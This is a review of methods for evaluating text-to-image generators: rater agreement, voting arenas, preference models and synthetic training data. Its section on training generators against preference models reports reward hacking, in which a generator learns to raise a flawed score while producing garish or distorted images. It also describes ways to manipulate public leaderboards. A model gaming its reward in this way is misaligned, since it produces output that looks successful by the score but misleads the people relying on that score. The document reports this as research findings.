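Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, report higher average agreement for their newer dataset, HPDv3 (76.5%), than for its predecessor, HPDv2 (59.9%). But they accepted only annotators who matched professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They also added high-quality photographs and images from newer generators, which may have made many pairs easier to judge. Both changes could raise agreement even if people's tastes were as varied as before.

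Earlier studies rarely reported enough for readers to check whether raters agreed. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used no human judges. Of the other 20, only four stated how many people rated each image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many had people judge fewer than 100 images per generator, but Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 for a stable ranking of the models they tested.

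### Careless raters and unclear questions

Otani and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement they could remove. They used 200 captioned images, half of them photographs and half made by Stable Diffusion, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement among ratings of the same image, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were distributed at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

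The first test changed only the wording. One group answered a general question about quality with ordinary labels, while another judged whether the image looked AI-generated or real. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 for the general question and 0.39 for the specific one. When people rated how well the image matched the text, more precise labels raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26. Unclear questions had therefore caused a good part of the disagreement.

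The second test kept the better wording and changed who could take part. All the raters came from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

| Raters admitted | Alpha for realism | Seconds per task | Stable Diffusion's realism | Photographs' realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 completed jobs, 99% approved | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
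| Amazon's "Masters" | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The fastest group rated Stable Diffusion only 0.97 points below real photographs, while the slowest rated it 1.93 points below. Careless ratings add bias as well as random error, and a larger sample would cancel out only the random error. If hurried raters give almost everything a high mark, a weak generator scores nearly as well as real photographs. The second row may partly reflect a better understanding of English, so the table doesn't measure carelessness alone.

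Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the two causes. They hid five videos with obvious answers among each rater's 40, and 44.2% of the raters got at least one clearly wrong. These raters had to hear the instructions again and redo the whole set, which lowered $a$ in the formula above from 0.25 to 0.18. Most had never heard of deepfakes, so many probably misunderstood the task.

Good raters with clear instructions can still disagree. Using only Masters as raters, Otani and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.41 for realism on images made from ordinary photo captions, but 0.13 on images made from DrawBench, a set of prompts with rare words, misspellings and long descriptions. They suspect that the DrawBench images are hard to judge because the generators often fail badly. Some of the difference may also come from how alpha is calculated. The first set included real photographs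 and the second did not, and alpha tends to fall when all the images are of similar quality, because $D_e$ shrinks.

### Taste, expertise and culture

If people disagree about a picture because their tastes differ, each person should still judge it similarly when they see it again. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this idea in 2006 when he had people rate the attractiveness of photographed faces more than once, and he found that private taste affected their ratings about as much as shared taste. Edward Vessel and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's tastes are more alike for faces and landscapes than for artworks and buildings. If the same holds for generated images, raters should agree more on portraits than on fantasy art.

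*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the choices in Pick-a-Pic. It fits a separate preference model for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, then tests each model on 50 of that user's choices that were left out of the fitting. A model can't learn anything from random clicks, but a lasting preference for, say, muted colours should help it predict later choices.

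Expertise affects some judgements too. In Peng and colleagues' study, raters who already knew about deepfakes mistook fewer of them for real videos, while age, gender and education made no significant difference. But knowing about one kind of flaw may not help a rater judge which of two landscapes is more beautiful.

All of those raters were from China, so the study can't show whether culture matters. Takahiko Masuda and colleagues compared East Asians and Americans in 2008 and found that East Asians preferred portrait photographs that showed more of the surroundings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups differed in what they considered harmful in generated images. A company that recruits all its raters in one country could easily mistake a local preference for a general one.

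### Public voting arenas

In a voting arena, a website visitor types a prompt, compares two images from unnamed generators, and votes. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry or Elo scores. LMArena and Artificial Analysis run such rankings for image generators. The voters know what they wanted, unlike the outsiders in the Pick-a-Pic test, and developers can't tune their models to a fixed list of prompts.

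The ranking depends on who visits the site. Suppose generator A wins 90% of votes among people who like photographic pictures and 10% among people who like illustrations. If 60% of the voters belong to the first group, A beats its rival with 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes. If only 40% do, A loses with 42%, even though neither generator has changed.

A vote also combines realism, appeal and faithfulness to the prompt, so an attractive picture may win even if it leaves out something the user asked for. Kirstain and colleagues noticed this in PickScore, a model they trained on users' choices. It often picked more attractive images than CLIP did, though these sometimes followed the prompt less closely.

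Competing companies can also bias a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena's ranking of language models let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, according to the paper. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of several scores does inflate the result. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. The same would happen in a ranking of image generators that allowed this practice.

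Hiding the models' names may not prevent cheating either. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise which language model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, and that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's rank. Image generators may be just as easy to recognise, since the classifiers that Ristori and colleagues trained on portraits identified nearly all the images from their own generators.

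### How preference models learn

Researchers also train networks to predict people's choices. Such a preference model takes in a prompt $T$ and an image $x$ and gives out a score $f(T, x)$. For a pair in which people preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$, Xu and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_w) - f(T, x_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that people made. If both images have the same score, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred image leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

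Xu and colleagues' model, also named ImageReward, predicted 65.1% of the choices on prompts it had not been trained on, compared with 54.8% for CLIP's similarity score. Two annotators agreed with each other about as often as ImageReward matched their choices, but a network might be able to do better. In the simple model above, a network that always picked the more popular image would match an individual annotator 78% of the time.

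PickScore predicted 70.5% of users' choices, while people who didn't know the users' intentions predicted 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, by which they mean better than people without that knowledge. Users would presumably predict their own choices more accurately.

Ma and colleagues' model, HPSv3, outputs a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. If one image scores 1 point higher than another, the ordinary formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. If each score also has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 62%. However, apart from choices collected from users of the image generator Midjourney, Ma and colleagues trained the model only on pairs where they were more than 95% confident in the annotators' verdict. The model learned mostly from clear cases, so its estimates are based on less evidence for images that people disagree about.

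Preference models can pick the best of several finished images. When PickScore, one such model, made the selection, human raters preferred its choice to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons.

### Training a generator to please the model

Developers can also train a generator to raise its score from a preference model. This is riskier than selecting finished images, because the generator may learn to make images that the preference model overrates. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) calls it "reward hacking" when the scores go up but people judge the images to be worse.

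Xu and colleagues observed a decline of this kind with RAFT, a method that repeatedly generates images, keeps those with the highest ImageReward scores and retrains the generator on them. Human raters compared the results with images from the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They preferred the retrained generator's images in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues' own method, ReFL, sends gradients from ImageReward back into the generator and mixes in ordinary training on real images. Raters preferred the ReFL generator's images in 58.8% of comparisons, but Xu and colleagues trained it for only one pass through the data, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last with longer training.

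The damage depends on what the score measures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B with several different scores. HPS, an earlier preference model from the same series as HPSv3, led to garish, over-saturated colours. A detector that checked for the requested objects led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. With every score, the generator also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

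To find out why the scores allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one with visible faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 133. The detector, which checks only for objects, gave both images the same score in 143. Combining HPS with the detector only partly solved the problem, since neither reliably detects such faults.

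Hong and colleagues then used about 200 example images to find the best instructions for a vision-language model that looks for faults. With these instructions, the model picked the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added this model to HPS during training, the realism score on a separate test called WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the score for looks fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A language model gives the WISE scores, and it rated images from the generator trained on HPS alone as more realistic than those from the untrained one, which scored 0.36. Training on a flawed score can therefore both improve many images and add new faults, and human raters would have to decide whether the result is better overall.

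### Narrower questions

Defenders of human evaluation can reply that people disagree mainly when the question is vague. Otani and colleagues' wording test supports this, as does a comparison between kinds of study. When Ghosh and colleagues asked whether a picture showed the objects in its prompt, pairs of people agreed 88% of the time, while Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on their overall preference 65.3% of the time. Bau and colleagues also gave their raters a narrow task, which was to accept or reject a name for a unit. Zhou and colleagues could reliably separate StyleGAN's portraits with truncation from those without it using 30 participants, at a total cost of $60.

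Narrow questions get more reliable answers, but partly because they leave out what people disagree about, such as style. They are therefore most useful when the images have a narrow purpose. A film studio may only need viewers not to notice that a background is artificial, so it is enough to measure how often viewers fail to tell generated images from real ones. An advertiser has more reason to ask which picture its own customers prefer.

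### Satellite images as training data

Some generated images are made to train other models rather than for people to look at. Çağlar and Temizel used generated satellite images to train segmentation models that map land cover, such as forest and water. This let them compare three measures of the same image collections: FID, people's realism ratings and the accuracy of the trained models.

In one part of the study, participants decided whether two images showed the same place. They were right 97.1% of the time when the images were identical and 94.1% when one was rotated. Rotation raised the FID of real images from 2.1 to 36.5. Çağlar and Temizel take this as evidence that FID is too sensitive to changes that hardly matter to people. But participants only judged whether the place was the same, so they might still have found the rotated image less realistic.

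The next table shows how well segmentation models labelled real images of Türkiye after training on different collections. Each figure is an F1 score averaged over six models. The score is 100 for perfect labels and falls when pixels are wrongly labelled or missed.

| Training images | FID | Realism, 1 to 5 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.1 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 16.9 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
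| StyleGAN3, varied selection | 16.7 | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.2 | 2.96 | 54.3 |
| Real and StyleGAN3 | 12.1 | 3.49 | 77.7 |
| Real and U-Net GAN | 21.3 | 3.25 | 77.6 |

Çağlar and Temizel conclude that neither FID nor human judgement reliably predicts usefulness. The first four rows support this only in part, because the four collections rank in the same order by FID as by F1 score. The mismatch appears when real and generated images are combined. The U-Net GAN's images had the worst FID and realism in the table and were poor training data by themselves, yet adding them to the real images raised the F1 score from 76.5 to 77.6. The gain is small compared with the reported variation of 0.4 and 0.7 points, and the combined collection was twice as large.

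The two StyleGAN3 rows show more clearly that the realism ratings don't measure variety. People found the images in the varied selection less realistic, but models trained on its 100,000 images did better than models trained on the 300,000 in the other collection. Participants rated one image at a time, so they couldn't notice that the larger collection was less varied.
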